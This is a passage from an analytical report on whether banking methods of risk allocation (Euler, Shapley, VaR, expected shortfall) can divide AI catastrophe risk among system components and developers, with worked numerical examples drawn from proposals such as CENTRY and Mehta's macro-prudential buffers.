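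Such a price may be needed because most people exposed to AI risk do not control it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that nearly every sector was vulnerable, but the experts assigned primary responsibility for most risks to developers and to governance bodies such as regulators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there is currently no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

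Numerical risk limits are common in other dangerous industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These specify which capabilities trigger extra safeguards, but not how much harm the company is willing to risk.

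### Budgets inside one organisation

A developer could start by dividing its own risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a company's risk tolerance as a budget that it can divide among different capabilities. A company that wanted to improve its models' coding could assign more of the budget to cyberattacks and less to other dangers. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, triggers a security requirement meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

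Experts would guide the division of the risk budget among capabilities by weighing each one's benefits and the company's priorities. A budget limits the risk an activity may create, and an Euler or Shapley share measures its actual contribution. A bank needs both, because a limit is useful only if managers can tell when a desk has exceeded it.

The Delegation Risk Framework, an online guide to budgeting risk in AI systems, borrows most directly from banking. Its page *Euler Allocation* argues that the method "directly transfers" to AI safety if the total is the probability that a system causes harm and developers can calculate how each subsystem affects that probability. But the page also identifies a major obstacle, the lack of a suitable AI safety risk measure that is homogeneous of degree 1, as Euler's theorem requires. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, for example, sort models into tiers,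 so they provide no smooth rate of change.

The page's budget example doesn't use Euler allocation. An AI research organisation has a harm budget of 10 million dollars a year. It gives 4 million each to research and engineering and 2 million to operations. Engineering passes 2 million to code generation, which divides it among a coordinator (500,000), the system that writes the code (800,000), a verifier (400,000) and a human check (300,000). The figures add up at every level because the designer chose them that way, and no step uses a derivative or a correlation.

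Simple addition is exactly right if the 10 million measures expected harm, the average over many possible years, and the components' harms themselves add up. Averages add no matter how closely the losses are correlated, and each component's Euler contribution is its own expected harm. But expected harm treats a certain loss of 1 million dollars the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1 billion. Banks hold economic capital because the second is much more likely to ruin them.

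If the 10 million is a limit on losses in a very bad year, adding up each activity's separate risk ignores diversification. With a sub-additive measure, the sum can overstate the total risk but not understate it, so it can forbid activities that the budget has room for. Euler shares would correct this by accounting for diversification.

*Quantified Risk Budgeting*, another page from the same framework, describes other requirements of a mature system, including a rule for how failures combine. One example is the fault trees that nuclear engineers use to trace an accident back to its causes. If any one of several rare failures would cause the accident, engineers add their probabilities. If the accident requires all of them, engineers multiply the probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent. Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would both fail in one case in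 10,000 if they were independent, but in one case in 100 if the same flaw always defeated both.

To encourage honest reporting of risk, the framework also suggests Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, which charge each participant for the cost its presence imposes on everyone else. These payments are calculated by comparing outcomes with and without the participant, and they generally don't add up to the total cost. A company might therefore have to choose between a charge that encourages honesty and one that assigns the whole risk. It would also need to check the reports, and the framework describes verification as the weakest part of AI safety.

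An algorithm in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) divides a probability instead of an amount of harm. It searches for the combination of AI agents that can complete a task with the lowest VaR. Testing every combination would take too long, so the algorithm splits the permitted probability of a large loss among the agents. For example, it might split 5% among three agents, giving them 2%, 2% and 1% chances of exceeding their own loss limits. By the union bound, the chance that at least one exceeds its limit is then no more than 5%, however the failures depend on one another. In experiments, the algorithm closely approximated both VaR and ES.

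### Separate budgets for data, hardware and models

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor for AI systems already in use, with separate budgets for a system's data, hardware and models. They define risk as expected harm and divide it into three parts:

$$R \approx R^{(D)} + R^{(H)} + R^{(M)}.$$

Each part must stay within its own budget, so that the total stays within the sum of the three.

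Nobody can observe these three risks directly, so CENTRY estimates them from the system's behaviour. Its statistical model has four hidden states: one that changes quickly and describes the system's interaction with its surroundings, and three that change slowly and describe the condition of the data, the hardware and the models. The program predicts the next interaction, measures how unlikely the actual one was under that prediction, and updates its estimates of the hidden states. It then adjusts the statistical model to make the observed behaviour more probable, with a penalty for moving the estimates too far from their previously expected values. The program could learn which behaviour points to which component by training on investigated incidents and on experiments that altered one component at a time.

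In Banerjee and Raju's example, an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines usually answers cautiously, and CENTRY predicts a cautious answer with 96% probability. Instead, the assistant confidently states, without citing a source, that two medicines need no special monitoring when taken together. The "surprise" of this answer is the negative logarithm of the remaining 4%, or 3.2, which exceeds the threshold of 2.5 for further investigation. An unusual answer may still be harmless, so CENTRY bases its response on the hidden states.

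The estimate for the data has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25, which gives a 97.7% probability that it is above zero, the example's threshold for risk. The corresponding ratings are 1.1% for hardware and 3.6% for the model. Only the data rating exceeds its limit of 30%. CENTRY therefore disables a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. It predicts that the data rating will then fall to about 2%.

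Banerjee and Raju chose these numbers for illustration and have not yet tested CENTRY on a real system. The ratings also can't serve as shares of the total, because a data rating of 97.7% means the data are probably in a risky state, not that they cause 97.7% of the expected harm.

The additive budget allows for one kind of dependence, that between component failures. Suppose an operator wants a 97% chance that none of three components exceeds its budget during the next ten steps. CENTRY can divide the remaining 3% equally among the 30 combinations of component and step, allowing each a 0.1% chance of failure. By the union bound, the 97% guarantee holds even if the failures are closely related, provided that CENTRY's probability estimates are accurate and its interventions can keep each risk that low.

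Keeping each component within its budget does not control harm that arises when components interact. Banerjee and Raju's limit on total risk is the sum of the three budgets plus an error term for such interactions, $\varepsilon$, which they give no method for estimating. An unreliable data source might cause 1 million dollars of expected harm a year with a cautious model, and an overconfident model might cause 1 million with reliable data. Together they might cause 12 million, because the model would present the source's errors as facts. If the monitor rated each component at 1 million, both could meet budgets of that size while the system caused six times their combined budget in expected harm.

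Banerjee and Raju intend the rating procedure to include the effects of interactions in the components' figures, but they don't specify how. Shapley allocation could do this by averaging what each component adds in each possible order. Each adds 1 million if it comes first and 11 million if it comes second, so each would receive 6 million. CENTRY could therefore use an allocation rule from banking, but only if someone could estimate the harm from each combination of components.

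### From components to companies

Dividing risk within one company is easier than dividing it among AI developers. A company can inspect its own components, test them together and replace one that contributes too much risk. Senior management can settle disputes between managers over their shares. No equivalent authority oversees all AI developers, and each company knows much more about its own models than about its rivals'.

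Separate company budgets also don't control dependence between companies. If two developers relied on the same flawed method, each could meet its own limit, but their systems could fail at once and do far more damage than one failure alone.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes that regulators impose capital surcharges on highly correlated AI models, although only in financial markets. Regulators would also test how the market would respond if many models received the same extreme signal. They could track an "AI Monoculture Index", the product of three estimates, one of which measures the models' similarity. The index gives one figure for overall exposure, so regulators would still need a rule for setting each model's surcharge.

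### Mehta's safety buffers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) goes furthest in applying bank regulation to the whole AI industry. It adapts six mechanisms from Basel III, the bank rules written after the 2008 financial crisis, to models that companies use internally. These models are often more capable than public ones, and regulators have less control over them. Companies would report dangerous findings to a government coordinator, which would alert specialist teams. Riskier models would also need larger safety buffers. Instead of money, these buffers would consist of extra testing, independent audits and restrictions on use.

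Three measures determine the buffer. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

$$\mathrm{ECAR}(m) = C(m) \times A(m) \times R(m)$$

where $C$ is the computing power used to train model $m$, $A$ is its autonomy and $R$ is its reach among users and other systems. Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and for those with fuller access. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure and in unfamiliar conditions.

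Mehta applies these to a hypothetical research agent, Model X:

| Measure | Result for Model X | Illustrative top-tier threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ or more | Strictest tier |
| CRTH | 588 weighted hours | At least 1,000 | More testing needed |
| ARS | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Not robust enough |

The best estimates of autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15, which would give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵ and keep Model X out of the top tier. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so Mehta uses the upper ends of the plausible ranges. The company must therefore restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing to a software pipeline until an independent audit is complete, and give it no new users or tools. Fuller disclosure might lower the requirement.

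The testing measure creates another useful incentive, because it gives a company in a hurry a good reason to let in outside testers. Model X has had 1,680 hours of testing, but the company's own team did 1,200 of them, which count as only 360 under Mehta's weights. The company needs another 412 weighted hours to reach the minimum. That would take 412 hours from fully independent testers with complete access, or 1,373 hours from the internal team.

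None of this divides a catastrophic risk among companies. A regulator could add up their ECAR figures and calculate each company's percentage, but two models with the same hidden flaw would count the same as two unrelated models. Mehta handles correlation separately, by having the coordinator track staff movements and shared training data, cloud providers and tools, and watch for warning signs such as one technique defeating the safeguards at two companies. Mehta acknowledges that nobody yet has the measurements needed to do this well, and that supervisors needed decades of regulatory reporting before they could measure the connections between banks.

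A further tier covers "Systemically Important AI Institutions", companies whose failure or compromise could seriously affect the whole AI industry. Their requirements would depend on their overall footprint as well as their individual models, similar to the surcharges large banks face. Small projects would have little paperwork.

Buffers would also tighten when AI advanced unusually fast. The trigger would be a Capability Surge Index, based mainly on the growth of total ECAR at these important companies over the previous few weeks to few quarters. The index would also include dangerous-capability test results and the pace of improvement on standard tasks. The coordinator would have to explain its response publicly but could use judgement, as bank supervisors do when credit grows quickly relative to the economy.

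ECAR measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leaders, so the index can miss increases across the whole industry. If every company's models became twice as autonomous, their autonomy scores would stay the same, and total ECAR would not rise unless the other two inputs captured the change. A model that stayed the same while its rivals improved would appear less dangerous. A fixed scale for autonomy and reach would be safer.

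Mehta acknowledges that the banking comparison has limits. AI companies have no balance sheet of capabilities for auditors to check, no market continually prices the danger they pose, and no central bank could step in after a catastrophe. Companies could also manipulate the measures, as banks have done with their own risk models. Basel now prevents those models from reducing a bank's risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation, and Mehta proposes standard scoring tables for AI to serve a similar purpose. Precise-looking ratios could also create false confidence, so Mehta proposes testing and revising the measures in pilot exercises. This is a good reason to start collecting the figures, but it does little to justify relying on them to decide that a model is safe to use.

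### The missing total

All these proposals would be more useful if developers could combine their separate risk estimates into one total. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies' safety frameworks usually judge each risk separately and either omit the combined risk or don't spell out how to judge it. Other industries combine risks using methods that range from weighted sums to models of how risks depend on one another, but little research has examined whether these methods work for advanced AI.

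One problem is that the harms have no common unit. A company might measure losses from cyberattacks in dollars and count deaths from a biological weapon, but have no convincing number for damage to public trust or human rights. A weighted sum could also let a large improvement in privacy offset a higher chance of a pandemic. A company could avoid this by rejecting any model with even one unacceptable risk, but it would then have no total to divide. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model.

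Even when experts use a common scale, the total depends on how the risks are related. In the survey of 272 experts, all 24 risks still had more than a 5% chance of catastrophe after companies and governments had taken cost-effective precautions, and five had more than 10%. Taking 10% for those five and 5% for the other 19, the probabilities sum to 145%, which is too high to be the chance of at least one catastrophe. That chance would be 78% if the risks were independent, 10% if they overlapped as much as possible, and 100% if they overlapped as little as possible.

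## Whether the probability of a catastrophe can be divided by formula

The 78% figure comes from multiplying the chances that each of the 24 catastrophes does not happen, and subtracting the result from 1. For independent sources with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The *Euler Allocation* page proposes applying the Euler rule to the total probability of a catastrophe. The derivatives are easy to calculate, but they do not add up to the total.

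### Independent sources

Suppose three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The total probability of a catastrophe is 2.970%. If one developer's probability rises slightly, the total rises by 0.9801 times as much, because the extra risk makes no difference when another developer causes a catastrophe. Multiplying this rate by 1% gives each developer an Euler-style contribution of 0.980%.

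| Each developer's probability | Total | Euler-style contribution of each | Sum of contributions | Left over (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.970% | 0.980% | 2.940% | 0.030 |
| 20% | 48.8% | 12.8% | 38.4% | 10.4 |

In general, the contribution is

$$p_i\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial p_i} = p_i \prod_{j \ne i}(1-p_j),$$

which is the chance that developer $i$ causes a catastrophe and nobody else does. The contributions therefore sum to the chance that exactly one developer causes a catastrophe, and the remainder is the chance that two or more do. For the 24 risks in the survey, the contributions sum to 35%, less than half of the 78% total.

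The same expression gives the with-and-without contribution. When the other probabilities stay fixed, the total rises in a straight line with $p_i$, so cutting a developer's risk by 1% lowers the total by exactly a hundredth as much as removing the developer would. In a bank, Euler shares include the part of the total that with-and-without contributions leave out, but for independent catastrophes Euler shares leave it out too.

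The sums fall short because, as Tasche showed, derivatives add up to the total only for measures that are homogeneous of degree 1, and the probability is not. Doubling all three probabilities from 1% to 2% multiplies the total by 1.98. Doubling them from 20% to 40% raises the total from 48.8% to 78.4%, a factor of only 1.61.

Some measures that fail this test are easy to repair. *Capital allocation and tail central moments for the multivariate normal mean-variance mixture* (Calderín-Ojeda, Chen and Tan, 2026) studies measures of how widely losses scatter within the tail. One of these, based on cubed losses, always grows eightfold when every loss doubles, so its cube root doubles and Euler allocation applies to the root. The probability of a catastrophe cannot be repaired this way, because no single power makes it double whenever the individual risks double. For three equal risks, the required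 power is 1.01 when each risk starts at 1% and 1.46 when each starts at 20%.

### Adding logarithms instead

The chances of avoiding a catastrophe multiply when the sources are independent, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

$$-\ln(1-P) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln(1-p_i).$$

A 20% probability becomes 0.223 on this scale. Three such figures sum to 0.669, which converts back to a probability of 48.8%. Each figure is a hazard, the average number of catastrophes per year if they arrived at a constant rate and the world could suffer more than one. Independent hazards add, so Euler, Shapley and with-and-without calculations all assign each developer its own hazard.

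Hazards also add over time. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) measure an AI agent's risk as $1-(1-h)^T$, where $h$ is the chance of a harmful action at each step and $T$ is the number of steps before a human reviews the work. They write that doubling $T$ more than doubles the probability when $h$ is small, but their formula gives slightly less than double. With a 0.1% chance per step, doubling the steps from 100 to 200 raises the probability from 9.5% to 18.1%, while the hazard doubles exactly.

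Shapley allocation needs no logarithms. If one developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and another has 10%, the total is 28%, because the two overlap in 2% of cases. Shapley allocation splits the overlap equally and gives them 19% and 9%. Dividing the 28% in proportion to their hazards gives almost the same answer, 19.02% and 8.98%.

For small independent risks, the choice of rule hardly matters. In the 1% example, a developer's share is 0.98%, 0.99% or 1.00%, depending on whether a regulator uses the derivative, the Shapley share or the developer's own probability. An additive budget like Banerjee and Raju's would also work well enough, since three limits of 1% add up to 3% and the true total is 2.97%. The rules differ more when sources share a cause or can cause a catastrophe only in combination.

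### A flaw that several developers share

Suppose three developers use a training method with a hidden flaw. The flaw has a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe as long as at least one of them is operating. Each developer also has a separate 0.2% chance of causing one in some other way. The total is

$$1 - 0.992 \times 0.998^3 = 1.394\%.$$

The first developer to start operating adds 0.998 percentage points, because it brings the flaw. The second and third add about 0.198 points each. If any one of the three withdrew, the flaw would remain, so each developer's with-and-without contribution is about 0.198 points. These contributions sum to 0.593 points and leave more than half of the total unassigned. Shapley allocation averages the three additions and gives each developer 0.465 points.

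Logarithms do not solve this problem. Each developer alone has a probability of 0.998%, or a hazard of about 0.0100. Three of these add up to 0.0301, more than twice the true hazard of 0.0140. The hazards add correctly if the regulator lists causes instead of developers, with 0.0080 for the flaw and 0.0020 for each developer's separate risk. But the regulator would still have to decide how to divide the flaw's 0.0080 among the developers.

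Shapley allocation divides the total equally, so each share depends on the number of developers. If a fourth developer adopts the same flawed method, the total rises to 1.591% but each share falls to 0.398%, which makes the first three developers look safer.

A charge based on the probability of at least one catastrophe would also encourage developers to copy one another, although a charge for correlation should discourage this. The fourth developer adds only 0.197 points to that probability if it uses the flawed method, but 0.984 points if it uses a different method with its own independent 0.8% flaw.

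For an event that can happen only once, such as human extinction, the lower figure is correct, because four developers who share one flaw create fewer ways for it to happen than four with separate flaws. But if several systems failing together would do more damage than one, the probability of at least one failure does not capture the main danger of sharing a method. A regulator would then need a measure that includes the size of the loss.

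### A catastrophe that needs two sources

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, but only if an attacker can combine two developers' models. Each model's with-and-without contribution is the whole 1%, so the two sum to 2%. The derivatives give the same result if the probability is proportional to the size of each developer, because a 10% increase in either developer's size raises the total by 10%. Shapley allocation gives each developer 0.5%, the average of the zero it adds if it joins first and the 1% it adds if it joins second.

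An equal split may seem unfair if one model designs the weapon and the other only translates the instructions. The formula still gives them equal shares because it uses only the risk of each group, and neither model is dangerous alone. The Aumann–Shapley value can give them different shares if the probability responds differently to each developer's size. If doubling the first developer's size quadrupled the probability while doubling the second's only doubled it, the first would receive two-thirds of the total and the second one-third. But these shares would reflect how the probability responds to size, which may have little to do with how much each model helped the attacker.

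Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they divide cases of a disease among its causes. They often calculate an attributable fraction, the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without a particular exposure. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* points out that these fractions can sum to more than 100% when there are several exposures. It instead estimates a weight for each class of "causal pie", a set of causes that together produce the disease, and these weights sum to 100%.

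A regulator could do the same for AI by listing the 1% under the pair of models and the 0.8% under the shared flaw. This would avoid counting any risk twice and show safety researchers where to look, but it would not produce a figure for each company.

Attributable fractions can also fail to add up for a simpler reason. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk of cancer, and a different 30% have one that triples it. The standard formula gives 16.7% and 37.5%, which sum to 54.2%, although the two exposures together account for only 44.4% of cases. The sum is too high because each calculation leaves the extra cases caused by the other exposure out of the total. Measured against all cases, the fractions are 11.1% and 33.3%, which sum to the correct 44.4%. AI developers could make a similar mistake if each calculated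 its percentage of the total risk without including the risk from its rivals.

### VaR and expected shortfall for an all-or-nothing loss

Banks avoid some of these problems by dividing an amount of money instead of a probability, but if that amount is VaR, it can miss a rare catastrophe. Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, and otherwise causes none. Its 99% VaR is zero, because it does no damage in 99.9% of years. The VaR stays at zero even if the chance rises to 1%, then jumps to $1 billion once the chance exceeds 1%.

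At some confidence levels, VaR has no natural definition. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) distinguishes a lower and an upper version of the cut-off between ordinary and extreme outcomes. The two usually coincide, but for this system at exactly the 99.9% level, one gives a VaR of zero and the other a VaR of 1 billion.

ES has no such gap, provided that the calculation handles jumps correctly. Written for losses, with $v$ for the VaR, Acerbi and Tasche's definition is

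$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\Bigl(E[L\,\mathbf{1}_{\{L \ge v\}}] + v\,\bigl(1-\alpha-P(L \ge v)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\{L \ge v\}}$ is 1 if the loss is at least $v$ and 0 otherwise. The second term corrects for cases that sit exactly at the cut-off and only partly belong to the tail.

At the 97.5% level, the worst 2.5% of years consist of the 0.1% with a disaster and another 2.4% without one. The ES is therefore 0.1/2.5 of 1 billion dollars, or 40 million, which is 40 times the expected loss of 1 million. Two common shortcuts give very different answers. VaR is zero here, so the average of all losses at or above VaR includes every year and is only 1 million, while the average of losses strictly above VaR is 1 billion.

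The factor of 40 is the same for a loss of any size and any probability up to 2.5%. Nagaraj and Lee prove the general result that a loss of 1 with probability $p$ has an ES of $p/(1-\alpha)$ whenever $p \le 1-\alpha$.

This makes ES easy to divide. If the chance that any developer causes a loss is below 2.5%, every possible loss falls within the worst 2.5% of years, and the total ES is 40 times the total expected loss. Expected losses always add up, so the proportional, Euler, Shapley and with-and-without methods all assign each developer 40 times its own expected loss.

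The shares add up neatly because correlation between the developers' losses does not affect ES in this case. Suppose five developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing 200 million dollars of damage. The total ES is 40 million dollars whether their disasters are independent or always happen together. A developer that copied its rivals' flaws would increase the correlation without increasing its own share.

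With many more sources, ES does reflect dependence. Suppose 1,000 AI agents each have a 0.1% chance of causing $1 million of damage. If they fail independently, the total ES is about $3.9 million. If they all fail together because they rely on the same model, it is $40 million. Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding more agents cannot remove the part of the risk that comes from a shared shock. This matters to a company that runs thousands of agents, but much less to a regulator concerned with five developers and very rare disasters.

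Raising the confidence level creates a different problem. At 99.9%, the ES of a single $1 billion disaster is the full $1 billion whenever the disaster's probability is at least 0.1%. A developer that reduced that probability from 1% to 0.2% would therefore not lower its ES. To avoid both problems, a regulator would need a confidence level that makes the tail wide enough to reward lower probabilities but narrow enough to reveal correlation. With a few rare sources of risk, there may be no such level.

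ES also cannot divide a loss with a joint cause. If the two-model catastrophe would cost 1 billion dollars, its expected cost is 10 million and its ES is 400 million. To calculate Euler shares, the regulator must first decide how much of the 1 billion to attribute to each developer. If it decides on 70% and 30%, the Euler shares are 280 million and 120 million. A bank can usually skip this decision, because a failed loan belongs to the business line that made it, whatever caused the borrower to default.

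A share of ES is also less useful when no one can hold money against the loss. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI safety has no equivalent of bank capital. Harm has no common unit, and safeguards are not interchangeable the way euros are. Spare capacity for human review, for example, cannot serve as a backup system. Some harms are also irreversible, so a reserve cannot make up for them. This is a strong argument against treating the 40 million as a safety buffer, although a regulator could still use the figure to compare developers.

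### Repairs for risks that do not scale

The most practical fix is one Boonen and colleagues devised for insurers. In their model, a business line's losses come partly from independent claims and partly from common shocks, which affect every policy in the line and cause losses in proportion to its size.

If an insurer has two lines, each with a variance of 1, and all claims are independent, the total standard deviation is 1.414. Selling 1% more policies in one line raises its variance by 1%, which gives an Euler-style contribution of 0.354. The two contributions sum to 0.707, half of the total. Boonen and colleagues instead enlarge every existing claim by 1%, as if the insurer took a slightly larger stake in the same policies. This raises the line's variance by about 2%, so each contribution becomes 0.707 and the two sum to 1.414.

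The repair works because it changes only the risk of parts of lines, not the risk of any whole line or group of whole lines. When the risk measure is the standard deviation or ES, the repair never overstates the risk of a part, so the shares never overcharge any part of the business.

In one of their examples, the Aumann–Shapley value does overcharge part of the business. Two lines have a total standard deviation of 1.058, of which the Aumann–Shapley value allocates 0.190 to the first and 0.868 to the second. A business made up of all of the first line and half of the second would then carry 0.624, although its standard deviation on its own is only 0.604. The repaired Euler rule allocates 0.104 to the first line and 0.954 to the second, so the same business would carry 0.581, which is below its standalone figure.

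Boonen and colleagues also give a formula for ES shares that add up to the total even when the risk measure is not smooth. It splits the total of 103.2 equally between the two independent loans of 100, a case where ordinary Euler allocation gives no allocation. However, the shares still jump to 23.2 and 80.8 when one loan grows to 101.

No such fix is possible with VaR. The two independent loans have a positive VaR together but none separately, so any division of the combined VaR assigns at least one loan more than it would have alone.

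The method could be useful for damages that a developer has to pay in money. An insurer can take on 10% of a company's liabilities and lose exactly a tenth of what the company loses, but a 10% share of human extinction has no meaning. The model also assumes that the ordinary claims are independent, although Boonen and colleagues suggest that a weaker assumption might be enough.

The Aumann–Shapley value applies more widely because it does not require risk to scale in proportion to size. *Capital allocation for cash-subadditive risk measures* (2023) extends the method to cases where an extra euro of reserves reduces risk by less than a euro, and the shares still add up to the total. But the method requires risk to grow smoothly from zero, and the risk from a shared flaw may not grow that way.

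In the example with three developers, the flaw is present however small the developers are. As they grow from almost nothing to full size, the total rises from 0.8% to 1.394%. The Aumann–Shapley calculation divides only this increase of 0.594 percentage points, so it leaves out the 0.8% that comes from the flaw. *Scalar systemic risk measures and Aumann-Shapley allocations* (2021) contains related examples from finance, in which one formula fails because the risk measure is not smooth at zero, and the shares from an alternative formula do not always add up to the total.

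The regulator could instead treat each developer's size as the probability that it operates. The risk would then rise smoothly from zero to 1.394%, and each developer would receive 0.465%, the same as its Shapley share. This is a reasonable way to divide the total, but it no longer describes how the risk changes when a developer grows by 1%.

### When one developer's growth changes the others

All these repairs assume that one developer can change size without changing how dangerous the others are, but a developer that expands may lead its rivals to shorten their safety tests.

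Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If either grows by 10%, its own probability rises by 10%, and its rival reacts in a way that raises the rival's probability by 5%. Each developer's Euler-style contribution is 1.485 percentage points. The two contributions sum to 2.970%, more than the actual total of 1.990%, because the rule assigns each developer its own risk and half of its rival's. If the regulator ignores the reactions, the contributions sum to 1.980%, but they understate how much the total would rise if either developer grew.

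Nagaraj and Lee model a similar effect among AI agents that respond to one another. In their simplest version, each agent's harm equals its own initial harm plus a fixed fraction of the average harm from the others. If that fraction is one-half, the total harm is twice what it would be if the agents did not respond to one another.

Applied to two developers, the model shows how far the allocation rules can disagree. Suppose that the first would cause 10 million dollars of expected harm a year by itself and the second 4 million, and that each also adds harm equal to half of the other's:

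| | First developer (millions) | Second developer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if it operated alone | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Harm from its own systems when both operate | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Euler contribution | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Shapley share | 17 | 11 | 28 |
| With-and-without contribution | 24 | 18 | 42 |

Euler allocation works in this case because the total doubles when both developers' initial harms double, so reactions between rivals do not always prevent a division. But a regulator would have to choose whether to assign the first developer 57%, 61% or 71% of the same 28 million. The share is 57% if harm is counted where it occurs and 71% if it is traced back to the developer that set it off.

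The calculation becomes less reliable if developers react more strongly in a crisis. If the fraction rose from one-half to four-fifths, the total would rise from 28 million to 70 million. Nagaraj and Lee show that such a change can act as a common cause even among agents that share no flaw, because they all become more responsive at once.

Epidemiology offers a way to include reactions in a Shapley calculation. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, divided the risk of stroke among causes such as poor diet, smoking and high blood pressure. They removed the causes one at a time and averaged the results over many possible orders. Better diets also lower blood pressure, so after each removal they recalculated the causes that depended on the one removed. The contributions added up to the reduction from removing all the causes, whatever the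 order.

A regulator could treat developers the same way, by predicting how the others would behave after each one left. Ferguson and colleagues had data from a stroke study covering 32 countries, but still had to assume that they knew which causes affected which others and that no important common cause was missing. With five developers, the regulator would need the probability of catastrophe for all 32 possible groups of developers, including the empty one, but could observe only the group that exists.

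## Whether joint rare losses can be estimated well enough

A bank can't observe most combinations of its business lines either, so it simulates them. Its risk department builds a statistical model of the losses, draws thousands or millions of simulated years from it, and calculates the total risk and each line's share of it. Even when the model is exactly right, the shares are much harder to estimate than the total.

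### Why a share is harder to estimate than a total

If a bank simulates 10,000 years and measures ES at the 99.9% level, its estimate depends on the ten worst years. The bank as a whole loses a large amount in all ten, but a single business line may lose money in only one of them.

Suppose a line loses 100 million euros in one in ten of the bank's worst years and nothing in the others, so its true contribution is 10 million. The line has a 35% chance of no losses in the ten simulated tail years, which would make its estimated contribution zero, and a 26% chance of two or more, which would make the estimate at least twice the true figure. With a million simulated years, the tail would contain 1,000 years, and the typical error would fall from 95% of the true contribution to 9.5%.

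A VaR contribution is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the years in which the bank's loss exactly equals VaR. Glasserman (2005), in *Measuring Marginal Risk Contributions in Credit Portfolios*, describes the task as estimating the chance that a borrower defaults, which is rare, given an extreme loss for the whole portfolio, which is even rarer.

Relying on a single loss level can give strange results even when the bank knows every probability. *Some Properties of Euler Capital Allocation* (Holden, 2024) gives an example with two independent assets. The first has a 0.75% chance of losing 200, and the second has a 0.75% chance of losing 100. The 99% VaR of the pair is 100. The total loss is exactly 100 only when the second asset alone loses, so Euler allocation assigns the whole VaR to the second asset and nothing to the first, which could lose twice as much.

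ES avoids this problem, but its estimates can be less stable. In *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk* (2002), the Bank of Japan researchers Yamai and Yoshiba concluded that ES, unlike VaR, is easy to divide among sources of risk. But Tasche cites them as finding that estimated Euler contributions to both measures are very volatile.

Their simulations of total risk help to explain this. In a Japanese summary of their work, *バリュー・アット・リスクと期待ショートフォールの比較分析* (2002), they draw losses from a family of distributions with an adjustable index. An index of 2 gives the normal distribution, and lower values make extreme losses more common. They then divide the standard deviation of the estimates by their average:

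| Index | Relative error of VaR | Relative error of ES |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (normal) | 5% | 5% |
| 1.9 | 8% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 591% |
| 1.1 | 30% | 4,761% |

The last rows describe extraordinarily heavy tails. For portfolios closer to those of real banks, with concentrated loans or options that pay out only after extreme price movements, the error of ES was about 1.5 times that of VaR. Isogai (2014), in *Benchmarking of Unconditional VaR and ES Calculation Methods*, also found ES more biased and less stable at high confidence levels. ES is an average, so a few enormous losses can dominate it, and a sample may contain too many of them or none.

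### Smoothing over nearby losses

Banks can make VaR contributions more stable by including years in which the total loss was close to VaR. One method is kernel smoothing, which Tasche (2008), in *Capital allocation for credit portfolios with kernel estimators*, applies to loans. The bank simulates $T$ years, estimates VaR and discards any years without losses. It then gives each remaining year a weight from a bell curve centred on VaR, so that years with totals near VaR count most. Line $i$'s estimated contribution is the weighted average of its losses:

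$$\hat K_i = \frac{\sum_t L_i^{(t)}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{VaR}-L^{(t)}}{h}\right)}{\sum_t \varphi\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{VaR}-L^{(t)}}{h}\right)}$$

Here $L^{(t)}$ is the bank's loss in simulated year $t$, and the bandwidth $h$ controls how quickly the weights fall. Tasche sets $h$ to $1.06\,\sigma\,T^{-1/5}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the simulated totals, so the curve narrows as the sample grows.

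The choice of bandwidth can change the contributions considerably. In the earlier example of a bond desk and a share desk, the 95% VaR of 8 million split into 11 million and minus 3 million, because only the sixth-worst outcome counted. If the 94 better outcomes are all large profits and the bandwidth is 2 million, the fifth-worst outcome gets 61% as much weight as the sixth-worst, and the fourth-worst gets 14%. The contributions then become 7.5 million and 1.5 million.

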